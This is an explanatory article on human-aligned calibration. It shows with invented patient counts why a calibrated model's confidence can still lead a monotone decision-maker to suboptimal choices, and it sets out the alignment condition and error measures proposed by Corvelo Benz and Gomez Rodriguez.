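# Human-aligned calibration: matching a model's confidence to the decision-maker's own confidence

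## Two confidence values and one decision

Human-aligned calibration is a property of the confidence values that a predictive model gives to a person who makes the final decision. A doctor might use a risk model to decide whether to treat a patient, or a bank officer might use a default model to decide on a loan. Along with its prediction, the model supplies a probability to help the person judge how much to rely on the prediction. The standard advice to developers is to calibrate this probability so that, for example, about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out positive.

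Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibration alone is not always enough. The person making the decision also has some confidence in their own opinion. A model's confidence can be accurate on average over all cases but inaccurate among the cases where, for example, the person feels fairly sure. Human-aligned calibration therefore adds a condition that relates the model's confidence to the person's. The theory uses a decision problem simple enough to describe in full.

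### The doctor's problem

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient before knowing the outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient would benefit from treatment and 0 if not. A model uses recorded features x, such as age and test results. The doctor also sees x and may have private information v that the model doesn't have, such as how the patient walked into the room. The doctor uses this information to form the human confidence h, a probability that Y = 1, and then sees the model confidence b, which is the model's probability that Y = 1. The doctor then decides and receives a utility u(decision, outcome), a number that weighs the patient's health against the cost of treatment. For example, u(1,0) is the utility when the doctor treats a patient who does not benefit.

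The order matters because seeing b first would influence h. The theory also assumes that h has a few ordered levels, such as low, middle and high, since behavioural studies suggest that people's confidence changes in a few distinct steps. These levels need not be accurate probabilities.

A decision policy is a rule that turns the pair (h, b) into a decision. This is a simplification, because private information can affect the decision only by changing h. A doctor who gives b less weight today because the model had no information about the patient's limp is using a richer rule than the theory allows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez do allow for chance, so two patients with the same h and b may get different decisions, for instance because resources are short.

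Instead of b, many real systems display a predicted label and the probability that the label is right, as in "no benefit, 80% confident". If the label is "benefit", b equals the displayed confidence; if it is "no benefit", b is one minus the displayed confidence, here 0.2. Conversely, a b above 0.5 means the label "benefit" with confidence b, and a b below 0.5 means "no benefit" with confidence 1 − b. The two forms carry the same information, but a rise in displayed confidence from 80% to 90% may be a reason to treat or a reason not to, depending on the label. A rise in either b or h always favours treatment, so we can talk about both going up together.

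### The treatment threshold

Suppose the doctor knew that this patient's chance of benefit was p. Treating would then bring an expected utility of p·u(1,1) + (1 − p)·u(1,0), and not treating would bring p·u(0,1) + (1 − p)·u(0,0). For a patient who would benefit, the right decision is worth G₁ = u(1,1) − u(0,1) more than the wrong one; for a patient who would not, it is worth G₀ = u(0,0) − u(1,0) more. Treating is better when the first sum is larger than the second, which comes down to

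p · G₁ > (1 − p) · G₀.

Collecting the terms in p and dividing by G₁ + G₀ gives the rule "treat if p > c", with

c = G₀ / (G₁ + G₀).

The division is valid if the right decision has higher utility than the wrong one for each outcome, that is, u(1,1) > u(0,1) and u(0,0) > u(1,0). *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) assumes these two inequalities, while the 2023 paper assumed slightly more. The inequalities also place c strictly between 0 and 1, so treatment is the better decision for some values of p but not for others.

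For example, a treatment might have a small downside but sometimes a large benefit. Treating a patient who benefits has utility 9, treating one who does not has utility −1, and leaving a patient untreated has utility 0 either way: u(1,1) = 9, u(1,0) = −1, u(0,0) = u(0,1) = 0. (Equal values for the untreated are natural when nobody can find out whether an untreated patient would have benefited.) Then G₁ = 9, G₀ = 1 and c = 1/10, so the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of benefit is above 10%. The expected utility of treatment is 2.7 − 0.7 = 2 at p = 0.3 and 0.45 − 0.95 = −0.5 at p = 0.05.

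Medical statisticians write the same rule more briefly. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) use P for the profit from treating someone with the disease and L for the loss from treating someone without it. The threshold is then L/(L + P), which is again 10% when P = 9 and L = 1. They stress that the ratio is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. One can also start with a threshold and work out the values behind it. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

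When the threshold is low, the predicted label may also matter little. A patient with b = 0.3 gets the label "no benefit" with 70% confidence, but if b is right, the doctor should still treat that patient.

### What calibration buys

The doctor knows b but not p. Calibration makes b a fair substitute for p in one sense: among all cases with model confidence b, a fraction b turn out positive. The following invented counts describe a calibrated model and 1,000 patients, with the utilities from the example above.

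| Model confidence b | Patients | Patients who would benefit | Share who would benefit | Total utility of treating the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 5% | −200 |
| 0.20 | 400 | 80 | 20% | +400 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 70% | +1,200 |

A doctor who uses only b cannot tell the patients within a row apart, so they can only decide row by row. Treating a row is worthwhile when its share of positive outcomes is above c. Calibration means that this share equals b, so comparing b with c gives the right decision for every row. Here the doctor treats the lower two rows and gains 1,600, compared with 1,400 from treating everyone and 1,200 from treating only the patients labeled "benefit".

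The general proof works the same way. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, groups the cases by prediction and, because the model is calibrated, replaces the true frequencies in each group with the predicted ones. The best action for the prediction is then the best action for the group. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, state that acting as if a calibrated forecast were correct is the best of all policies that map predictions to actions, whatever the decision-maker's utility function. A second doctor with a threshold of 50% could therefore use the same model unchanged.

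The guarantee has limits even before the doctor's own opinion is considered. It holds on average over a row, not for each patient. A calibrated model can also be uninformative, as Simeone shows with a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall rate. In the table, that model would assign 0.24 to all 1,000 patients. It would be perfectly calibrated, the doctor would rightly treat everyone, and the total would be 1,400.

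Finite data also allow only approximate calibration. The 2023 paper uses a tolerance α, meaning that stated and true frequencies differ by at most α after excluding at most a fraction α of the cases. With such errors, c may no longer be the best threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) derives the threshold that minimizes the worst-case loss for a given amount of miscalibration, and it differs from the threshold for perfect calibration.

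### Adding the doctor's own confidence

It makes sense to keep a doctor because h may contain information that b does not. If h added nothing to b, the hospital could automate the decision by thresholding b.

Suppose the doctor's confidence is low for 200 of the 400 patients with b = 0.20 and high for the other 200. In the low-confidence group 10 patients would benefit, and in the high-confidence group 70 would. The row still has 80 positive outcomes among 400 patients, so the model is as calibrated as before. But the chance of benefit is 5% in the low-confidence group, below the 10% threshold, and 35% in the high-confidence group, above it. Treating all 400 patients gives a net benefit of 400. Treating only the high-confidence group gives 500, because it avoids a net loss of 100 on the low-confidence group.

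The optimal policy applies this reasoning to every combination of h and b, treating the patient when the true chance of a positive outcome given both values is above c. No policy that uses h and b has a higher expected utility. But the doctor doesn't know this chance. The model reports 20% for both groups, and the doctor's "high" is a feeling with no guarantee of accuracy. Perfect calibration fixes the row's total at 80, but those 80 patients could be divided in any way between low and high human confidence.

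The doctor has to find a good way of combining the two values, presumably from experience. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume only that the resulting policy is monotone, which is all they mean by "rational" in their 2023 paper. Under a monotone policy, the doctor never becomes less inclined to treat when h or b rises. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when both values are 0.7 would, all else equal, also treat when both are 0.8.

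Monotonicity is a weak requirement. Treating everyone is monotone, and so is ignoring the model. The definition also doesn't fix how to trade one confidence value against the other. A doctor with h = 0.4 and b = 0.8 in one case, and h = 0.7 and b = 0.5 in another, may treat either, both or neither. The definition rules out a doctor who treats at some pair of values but would not treat if the model or the doctor were more confident that treatment would help. Most people would find such a rule perverse, and it is hard to see how a doctor would arrive at it without a great deal of data.

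People do seem to behave this way on average. In existing data on four prediction tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that the higher b was, the more people raised their own confidence after seeing it. They later ran a card game with 703 participants, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). The chance that a player finally guessed "red" rose with both the player's initial confidence in red and the model's. An individual may well deviate from these averages.

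### The puzzle

Experiments have often failed to find that calibrated confidence is useful. On this account it should be, because a person could rely on the model when it is confident and on their own judgment otherwise.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed alone and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, which the researchers had found to match actual frequencies very well. When the model's confidence was above 80%, those who could see it switched to the model's answer more often. Yet their final answers were no more accurate than those of participants who saw no confidence value, a result the researchers called "puzzling".

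Their explanation was that people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of its confidence. Its confidence alone was therefore never a reason to overrule it, even when it was unsure. To do better than the model, participants would have had to combine its confidence with their own sense of when they were right.

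A more recent experiment tested calibration itself. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues showed people rain forecasts or loan-repayment predictions from a neural network, either raw or corrected. The correction cut the average calibration error from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, and people's decisions followed the calibrated predictions about as closely as the raw ones. The study measured the correlation between decisions and predictions, not the quality of the decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated confidence values than with calibrated ones.

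The broader evidence is similar. Designers of such systems usually hope for complementarity, which means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. Beating the unaided person is much easier. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes, someone with a more accurate model can do so by always following its advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The combinations comfortably beat people working alone (a standardised difference of 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the model alone (−0.23). Whether people saw the model's confidence made no significant difference. The analysis did not separate calibrated from uncalibrated confidence, so it is only indirect evidence on the puzzle.

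It may also be too pessimistic. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and report that only 10 included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, people can hardly work out when to trust a model. Results were better by 0.34 on the same scale in the conditions with feedback, but this is tentative because the interval around the estimate just includes zero and no experiment in the set varied feedback directly.

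Decision-makers may lack practice or misread probabilities, and either could explain the puzzle. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked at the confidence values instead, and asked whether someone with unlimited practice and a monotone policy could always reach the optimal policy with a calibrated model.

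## Why a calibrated model can lead to worse decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that, with some calibrated models, every monotone policy performs worse than the optimal policy, however much practice the doctor has. An invented example of a small clinic shows how this happens.

### Thirty patients and two signs

Suppose that 30 patients come to a clinic and some of them have a disease. Treatment helps those who have it and nobody else, so Y = 1 means that the disease is present. The doctor checks for one sign by examining the patient. The model checks for another in a scan that the doctor cannot read. The disease is present exactly when one sign shows and the other does not. (Perhaps a harmless condition causes both signs at once.)

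| Signs that show | Patients | Patients with the disease | Human confidence h | Model confidence b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only the doctor's | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Only the model's | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The doctor's sign is present in 10 patients, 6 of whom have the disease, so a confidence of 0.6 is exactly right for them. It is absent in the other 20, 6 of whom have the disease, so a confidence of 0.3 is exactly right for them. The same counts hold for the model's sign, so both the doctor and the model are perfectly calibrated. The theory doesn't require the doctor to be calibrated, but because this doctor is, the trouble in this clinic does not come from poor judgment by the doctor.

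If a missed disease and a needless treatment are equally bad, then c = 0.5, and we can measure utility by counting the patients who get the right decision. A doctor working alone treats the 10 patients with h = 0.6, which is right for 6 of them, and leaves the other 20 untreated, which is right for 14, for a total of 20 right decisions out of 30. Comparing only the model's confidence with the threshold also gives 20.

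Averaging the two probabilities, an obvious way to combine them, leads to the right decision only for the 14 patients with neither sign. For the 4 patients with both signs, the average is 0.6, so the doctor treats them all, although none has the disease. For the 12 patients with one sign, it is (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the doctor treats none of them, although all are ill. Averaging does worse than the doctor alone, the model alone, or even treating nobody, which is right for 18 patients.

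Other rules do better. Since h and b each take two values here, there are four combinations, or cells. A monotone policy that treats the patients in one cell must also treat those in any cell where neither value is lower. Only six policies meet this requirement:

| Policy | Right decisions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 18 |
| Treat when both values are 0.6 (the result of averaging) | 14 |
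| Treat when h is 0.6 | 20 |
| Treat when b is 0.6 | 20 |
| Treat when at least one value is 0.6 | 26 |
| Treat everybody | 12 |

A monotone policy that involves chance amounts to a lottery over these six, so it cannot beat the best of them. The best monotone policy therefore gets 26 patients right. It is wrong for the 4 patients with both signs. To avoid these errors, the doctor would have to treat at h = 0.3 and b = 0.6 but not at h = 0.6 and b = 0.6. The optimal policy does this by treating a patient only when exactly one value is 0.6, and it is right for all 30.

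The doctor has enough information to tell who has the disease, because h and b together reveal both signs. The difficulty is that the model gives the same value, 0.6, to two different groups. Of the ten patients who receive 0.6, the 6 with h = 0.3 all have the disease, and the 4 with h = 0.6 do not. So 0.6 is correct for the ten patients together but badly wrong for each group.

### The theorem and the two cells behind it

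In Theorem 3 of their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that there are infinitely many decision problems in which the model is perfectly calibrated and human confidence is informative, yet every monotone policy has a strictly lower expected utility than the optimal one. "Informative" here means that the overall share of positive outcomes never falls as human confidence h rises. Without that requirement the result would be trivial, since a doctor whose high confidence went with fewer positive outcomes would do badly by following it.

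The proof uses a lemma about two cells. Call them A and B, and suppose that both h and b are at least as high in B as in A. Let p_A and p_B be the true chances of a positive outcome in the two cells, and suppose that they lie on opposite sides of the threshold in the wrong order:

p_A > c > p_B.

The optimal policy treats patients in A and leaves those in B untreated. A monotone policy cannot do both, because it must treat patients in B at least as often as those in A, so it makes avoidable errors in at least one cell.

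One can also work out the least it must lose. Treating a patient whose chance is p, rather than not treating, changes expected utility by p·G₁ − (1 − p)·G₀, which equals (G₀ + G₁)·(p − c). If the two cells hold shares w_A and w_B of all patients, any monotone policy loses at least the smaller of these two amounts per patient:

(G₀ + G₁) · w_A · (p_A − c)  and  (G₀ + G₁) · w_B · (c − p_B).

In the clinic, let A be the 6 patients with only the model's sign and B the 4 patients with both. With G₀ = G₁ = 1, each right decision is worth one point. Over all 30 patients, the two amounts are 2 · 6 · 0.5 = 6 and 2 · 4 · 0.5 = 4. The smaller amount, 4, is the gap between 30 and 26. A policy that randomizes between the two errors loses a weighted average of the two amounts, which is at least 4.

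A reversal between two cells does harm only when the threshold c lies between their true chances. If there is no such pair, the rule "treat wherever the true chance is above c" is monotone, so the doctor can be both monotone and optimal. Suppose two cells with chances of 60% and 40% are in the wrong order. This does no harm if the doctor's threshold is 10%, because both groups should be treated anyway. A doctor with a threshold of 50% should treat only the 60% group, which a monotone rule can't do. When b was the only information, one calibrated model worked equally well for every utility function, but this no longer holds when the doctor also uses h. Human-alignment, the condition that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose, rules out the reversals themselves, so it works for any threshold.

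The theorem establishes that bad cases exist but does not estimate how common they are. There are infinitely many examples simply because the inequalities are strict, so one can slightly change the counts in the clinic example, recompute the confidence values and still have a failure. According to the 2023 abstract, a rational decision-maker is "unlikely to discover" the optimal policy, but the theorem alone cannot support that claim about likelihood.

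The best monotone policy is always at least as good as the doctor's best policy alone, because ignoring b and treating when h is high enough is itself a monotone policy. The theorem therefore does not show that a calibrated model leaves the doctor worse off than no model. The doctor is sure to lose only part of the benefit that h and b could bring together, but a doctor who uses the wrong monotone policy, such as averaging in this clinic, can lose much more.

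### Calibrated on average over the doctor's confidence

The proof in the 2023 paper covers two situations. In one, among patients for whom the doctor has the same confidence, some with a higher model confidence have the disease less often than others with a lower one. This can happen even if the model receives h as an input, because calibration constrains only the average over all levels of h. The invented counts below show the effect with three levels of human confidence and a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives the number of patients with the disease.

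| Human confidence | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Middle | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| High | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| All patients | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The bottom row shows that the model is perfectly calibrated, and the last column shows that the doctor's confidence is informative. Within each value of b, the share of ill patients rises steadily with h. The only fault is in the middle row, where patients with b = 0.4 are ill more often than patients with b = 0.6.

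The optimal policy leaves the low group untreated, treats the high group, and in the middle group treats only the patients with the lower model confidence. It is right for 64 of the 80 patients. A monotone policy can treat all of the middle group, none of it, or only those with b = 0.6, and it is right for at most 62, the same number as a doctor who ignores the model. This calibrated model therefore improves decisions only if the doctor uses a non-monotone policy. The usual calibration check, which compares b with outcomes over all patients, would not reveal this problem.

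### A model with nothing left to learn

A better model would not always solve the problem. In the other situation that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez consider, b is the true probability of a positive outcome given the features x. They describe this as the usual ultimate goal in machine learning, and no model restricted to those features can have more accurate probabilities. They show that even then, for some informative doctors, every monotone policy is suboptimal.

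The clinic with 30 patients is an example of this. The model's only input is its own sign, and the true chance of disease is 0.6 with that sign and 0.3 without it, so more training data or a larger network would not change either number.

The doctor's confidence can rank patients in the wrong order when they have the same model input x. Over the whole clinic, disease is more common when the doctor's confidence is high (60%) than when it is low (30%). This order reverses among the 10 patients with the model's sign, where none of the high-confidence patients have the disease and all of the low-confidence patients do. Patients with the same x can receive different values of h because h also reflects v and the doctor's own characteristics, which the model can only average over. To repair the example, the developer would have to give the model the doctor's sign as an input or let b vary with h.

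Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, connects this result to the general claim that calibration is enough for good decisions. She writes that the claim can seem "to border on tautological" once one adds that it covers only people who decide from the prediction alone. The guarantee is therefore strongest when there is the least reason to involve an expert, since the decision uses nothing the expert knows beyond the prediction.

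### Is a monotone doctor rational?

Stated informally, the theorem is that a rational person may be unable to make optimal decisions with a calibrated model. This sounds paradoxical if "rational" has its usual meaning in decision theory, which is choosing the best action given what one knows. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), for example, uses as its benchmark a Bayesian who perceives the information perfectly and picks the action with the highest expected score. A Bayesian doctor who knew the joint distribution of h, b and Y (the counts in the clinic's table) would calculate the chance of disease in each cell, adopt the non-monotone policy and make the right decision for all 30 patients.

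(In that framework the Bayesian may only choose between the person's recommendation and the model's. When both signs show, both recommendations are to treat, so this agent would treat the 4 healthy patients and be right for 26. Studies that ask people to pick one of two answers impose the same restriction.)

A doctor who is rational in the usual sense can decide optimally with a calibrated model if they know how often each pair of values goes with a positive outcome. The theorem concerns people who lack this knowledge, or who have it but still act as if higher confidence makes a positive outcome more likely. Later papers word this a little more carefully. In 2025 Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called monotone behaviour a motivating assumption of their work, and in 2026 Corvelo Benz and colleagues put "rational" in brackets when restating the result.

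The counterfactual argument for the assumption is that a doctor who treats when both values are 0.7 would also have treated if both had been 0.8, with everything else fixed, including any chance factors that influenced the decision. This is persuasive if the doctor has no information beyond the two numbers.

But a person's confidence rises because something else has changed. In the clinic, the doctor's confidence h rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when the doctor's sign appears, but in a patient who already has the model's sign, the doctor's sign rules the disease out. A doctor who understood how the signs interact would have good reason to violate monotonicity.

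There is a better defence of the assumption, which starts from a Bayesian who knows less. Suppose the doctor knows that 12 of the 30 patients have the disease and that both confidence values are calibrated. The doctor doesn't know how the two signs are related and assumes that they occur independently among the ill and independently among the healthy. The combined chance then follows from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

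- Before any evidence, the odds of disease are 12 to 18, or 2/3.
- A confidence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 3/2, so a value of 0.6 multiplies the prior odds by (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4.
- A confidence of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 3/7, so a value of 0.3 multiplies them by (3/7)/(2/3) = 9/14.

Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives a 77% chance of disease when both signs show, 49% when one does and 22% when neither does. Under this assumption, the combined chance rises with h and with b whatever the numbers, so the resulting policy is monotone. The method is standard. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) note in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that when two experts' evidence is independent in this sense, their forecasts and the prior are enough to compute the optimal combined forecast.

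The assumption is false here, since the true chances are 0%, 100% and 0%. The doctor would treat only the 4 patients with both signs and be right for 14 of the 30, the same as with averaging. This doctor reasons correctly but still does worse than by ignoring the model, because of a plausible but wrong guess about how the two sources of evidence combine.

Another reason to study monotone policies is that people can hope to find a good one. With three levels of human confidence and ten possible model values, there are 30 cells and about a billion deterministic policies, but only 286 of these are monotone. A doctor who looked beyond those 286 would need to learn from past outcomes what to do in each cell separately. That is feasible in a clinic with four cells, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that it gets harder as the number of cells grows.

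### No fixed rule is safe either

A hospital might settle for less than the best policy and want only a fixed rule for combining h and b that never does worse than the doctor or the model alone. Earlier research on combining forecasts gave reasons to doubt that such a rule can be found. Arieli and colleagues describe two experts who each see one of two independent coin tosses and must forecast whether the tosses differ. One toss alone gives no information about this, so both experts always forecast 50%, although together they know the answer. Someone who hears only the forecasts can do no better than repeat 50%. The clinic example follows the same pattern, but its counts are uneven, so its confidence values, unlike the experts' forecasts, do reveal the signs.

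Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that combining forecasts is safer when, roughly, each further piece of information is worth less than the one before. With two experts, averaging their forecasts then achieves at least about 71% of the improvement that full information would bring, measured by squared error, compared with 50% for picking one expert at random. The clinic example falls far short of this condition, because learning one sign removes only a twelfth of the squared error of a forecast based on the overall rate alone, and then learning the other removes the remaining eleven twelfths.

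Those results concern the accuracy of forecasts. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied yes-or-no decisions, judged by the share that are right. They assume that the person and the model are both calibrated, and consider any deterministic rule that turns their two probabilities into a decision. A rule is "reliable" if, in every possible setting, it is right at least as often as the less accurate of the two. It is "non-collaborative" if it always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is certain. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative, so any rule that combines the two opinions beyond that exception will, in some setting, be right less often than either the person or the model alone.

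The standard is remarkably low, since the rule only has to match the worse of the two. The proof shows how to defeat any given rule, and averaging makes a good example. At h = 0.6 and b = 0.3 the average is 0.45, so averaging leaves the patient untreated, whereas the doctor alone would treat. The proof builds a setting in which this departure from the doctor's decision is always a mistake. Twelve patients are enough:

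| Patients | Disease | h | b | Average | Decision by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Not treated (wrong) |
| 2 | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | Not treated (right) |
| 7 | No | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Not treated (right) |

The doctor cannot tell the 3 ill patients from the 2 healthy ones in the next row, so the doctor's confidence that each of these 5 is ill is 3/5, or 0.6. The model cannot tell the 3 ill patients from the 7 healthy ones in the last row, so its confidence for each of these 10 is 3/10, or 0.3. Both are calibrated, but the doctor alone is right about 10 of the 12 patients, while the model alone is right about 9, and so is the average of the two confidences.

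In a second group of 12 patients, the roles of doctor and model are exchanged. Averaging again gets 9 right, while the doctor gets 9 and the model gets 10. Across all 24 patients, the doctor and the model each get 19 right, and averaging gets only 18. Combining the groups preserves calibration, because a stated probability that matches the observed frequency in each group also matches it in the combined group.

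The same construction works against any rule that departs from the doctor's decision at one pair of values and from the model's at another. With more than two parties, the proof builds one group for each party. The construction fails only if the rule always follows the same party's decision, apart from a technicality about probabilities of exactly one half.

Certainty is an exception because no further information can change a calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1. If all the patients given a 1 are ill, then so are all the patients in any subgroup of them. But five in every hundred patients given a 0.95 are healthy, and they may be the ones the doctor has doubts about. Peng and colleagues therefore see one safe form of collaboration, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other steps in only when certain. The version of their paper published in 2025 gives the example of automated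 line calls in tennis and offside calls in soccer. The exception is narrow, however, because no finite amount of data can establish that a model's 1 is never wrong.

The theorem is also specific to yes-or-no decisions. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging is reliable when the measure is squared error. In the 30-patient clinic, averaging reduces squared error but leads to fewer correct decisions. The doctor's probabilities and the model's each have a mean squared error of 0.220, and their averages have an error of 0.211. Yet decisions based on the averages are right for 14 patients instead of 20. Averaging gives all 12 ill patients a probability of 0.45, which has a lower squared error on average than giving half of them 0.6 and half 0.3, but puts them all on the wrong side of the threshold.

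### How the two theorems differ

Both theorems show that calibration is not enough, but neither follows from the other. In Theorem 3, there is a single distribution of patients on which every monotone policy does worse than the optimal policy. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the distribution can depend on the rule. For any rule, monotone or not, there is a distribution on which it does worse than both the doctor and the model. The assumptions also differ. Peng and colleagues assume that the person is calibrated too and score decisions only by whether they are right, while Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez require less of the person and allow for other utilities.

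In the 30-patient clinic, the best monotone policy treats a patient when at least one of the two confidence values is above 0.5. It is right for 26 patients, while the doctor and the model are each right for 20. Theorem 3 applies to the clinic because no monotone policy is right for all 30, but this one still does better than both the doctor and the model.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the same rule must fail elsewhere. Applying the construction to this rule produces a clinic of 82 patients in which the rule is right for 54, while the doctor and the model are each right for 62. Theorem 3 does not apply to that clinic, though, because treating only the patients about whom someone is certain is a monotone policy and is right for all 82. A doctor who knew only that both sets of probabilities were calibrated could not tell which of the two clinics they were in.

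Peng and colleagues attribute the success of many methods for combining predictions to conditions that the theorem leaves out. Some methods rely on independent errors. For instance, a majority vote of jurors is more accurate than a single juror when each is more likely right than wrong and they err independently. Other methods learn from past cases when to trust each source. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor and a model will err independently, since they judge the same patient and often use the same records, so the remaining option is to learn from data that include h, b and the outcome together.

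## The human-alignment condition and what it guarantees

In both the clinic of 30 patients and the table of 80, the problem came from two cells in the wrong order. Human-alignment is the condition that forbids such pairs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that when it holds, some monotone policy does as well as any other policy.

### The right order of cells

Write P(Y = 1 | h, b) for the true chance of a positive outcome among all cases with human confidence h and model confidence b. A model is perfectly aligned with a decision-maker if

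P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)  whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The human-alignment condition requires that the true chance never falls when both confidence values stay level or rise. It sets no rule for cases where one value rises and the other falls. For example, patients with h = 0.4 and b = 0.8 may be ill more or less often than patients with h = 0.7 and b = 0.5.

Alignment is a relation between a model and a person, so the same model can be aligned with one doctor and not with another. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez relied on this in their 2025 card game study. They gave three groups of players the same model and varied its alignment by changing which cards the players saw, which changed the players' own confidence.

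If no pairs are in the wrong order, the optimal policy is monotone for every threshold, so two doctors with the same confidence values but different utilities could share the model. This result is a corollary of the more general Theorem 5 in the 2023 paper.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also show that the optimal policy has a single cut-off, b*(h), for each level of human confidence h, and that the doctor should treat when b is above it. Because the true chance also rises with h, the cut-off never has to rise as the doctor becomes more confident. For example, the optimal policy might be to treat when b is above 0.6 if the doctor's own confidence is low, and above 0.3 if it is high.

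### Allowing for small violations

Real data rarely satisfy an exact inequality in every cell, and some cells contain too few cases for anyone to check. The approximate version, α-alignment, relaxes the condition in two ways, both governed by one small number α. First, at each level of human confidence, one may set aside up to a fraction α/2 of the cases. Second, among the cases that remain, the true chance may fall by at most α:

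P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) ≤ α  whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Suppose a doctor has high confidence about 300 patients, and only 10 of them receive b = 0.3. With α = 0.1, a developer may set aside up to 5% of the 300, or 15 patients, so a reversal involving those 10 doesn't count. If 100 of the 300 received b = 0.3, the developer could not set aside all 100. The limit applies to each level of h separately. A single limit for all cases would let a developer discard every patient about whom the doctor had high confidence, if there were few enough of them.

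Comparing neighbouring cells is enough to check for perfect alignment on a full grid. Checking for alignment within a tolerance also requires comparing distant cells, because small drops add up. For example, chances of 40%, 35% and 30% in successive cells fall by 5 points at each step but by 10 points overall.

### Measuring the misalignment

Two numbers summarise how far a model is from perfect alignment. The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest drop in the true chance over all pairs of cells with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′:

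MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)].

The expected alignment error (EAE) is the average drop over the same pairs, counting a pair in the right order as zero. If N is the number of pairs and [z]₊ means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, then

EAE = (1/N) · Σ [P(Y = 1 | h, b) − P(Y = 1 | h′, b′)]₊.

The following invented table has 600 patients, 100 in each cell, and shows how many of them would benefit from treatment.

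| Human confidence | b = 0.20 | b = 0.30 | b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| High | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Both levels | 40 of 200 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

Two pairs are in the wrong order. In the middle column, the chance falls from 40% to 20% as the doctor's confidence rises. In the "high" row, it falls from 30% to 20% as the model's confidence rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The MAE is the larger drop, 0.20. The EAE averages over 18 pairs, including the six that compare a cell with itself, so it is (0.20 + 0.10)/18, or about 0.017. The EAE is usually much smaller than the MAE because most pairs are in the right order.

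(The formula printed by Corvelo Benz and colleagues divides by the number of cells instead, which here would give 0.05. Their values for the card game nevertheless equal the ones published in 2025, when the formula divided by pairs.)

Neither measure accounts for the number of patients in a cell, and both depend on how finely one divides the confidence values. Finer cells average over fewer cases, so they reveal more real reversals but also produce more accidental ones. To limit these, the 2023 paper excludes cells with fewer than 30 samples from its calculations.

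### The bound on lost utility

Theorem 5 of the 2023 paper states how much a monotone doctor has to give up when alignment is only approximate. If a model is α-aligned with the doctor, there is a monotone policy whose expected utility is below that of the optimal policy by at most

α · [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 · (u(0,0) − u(1,0))].

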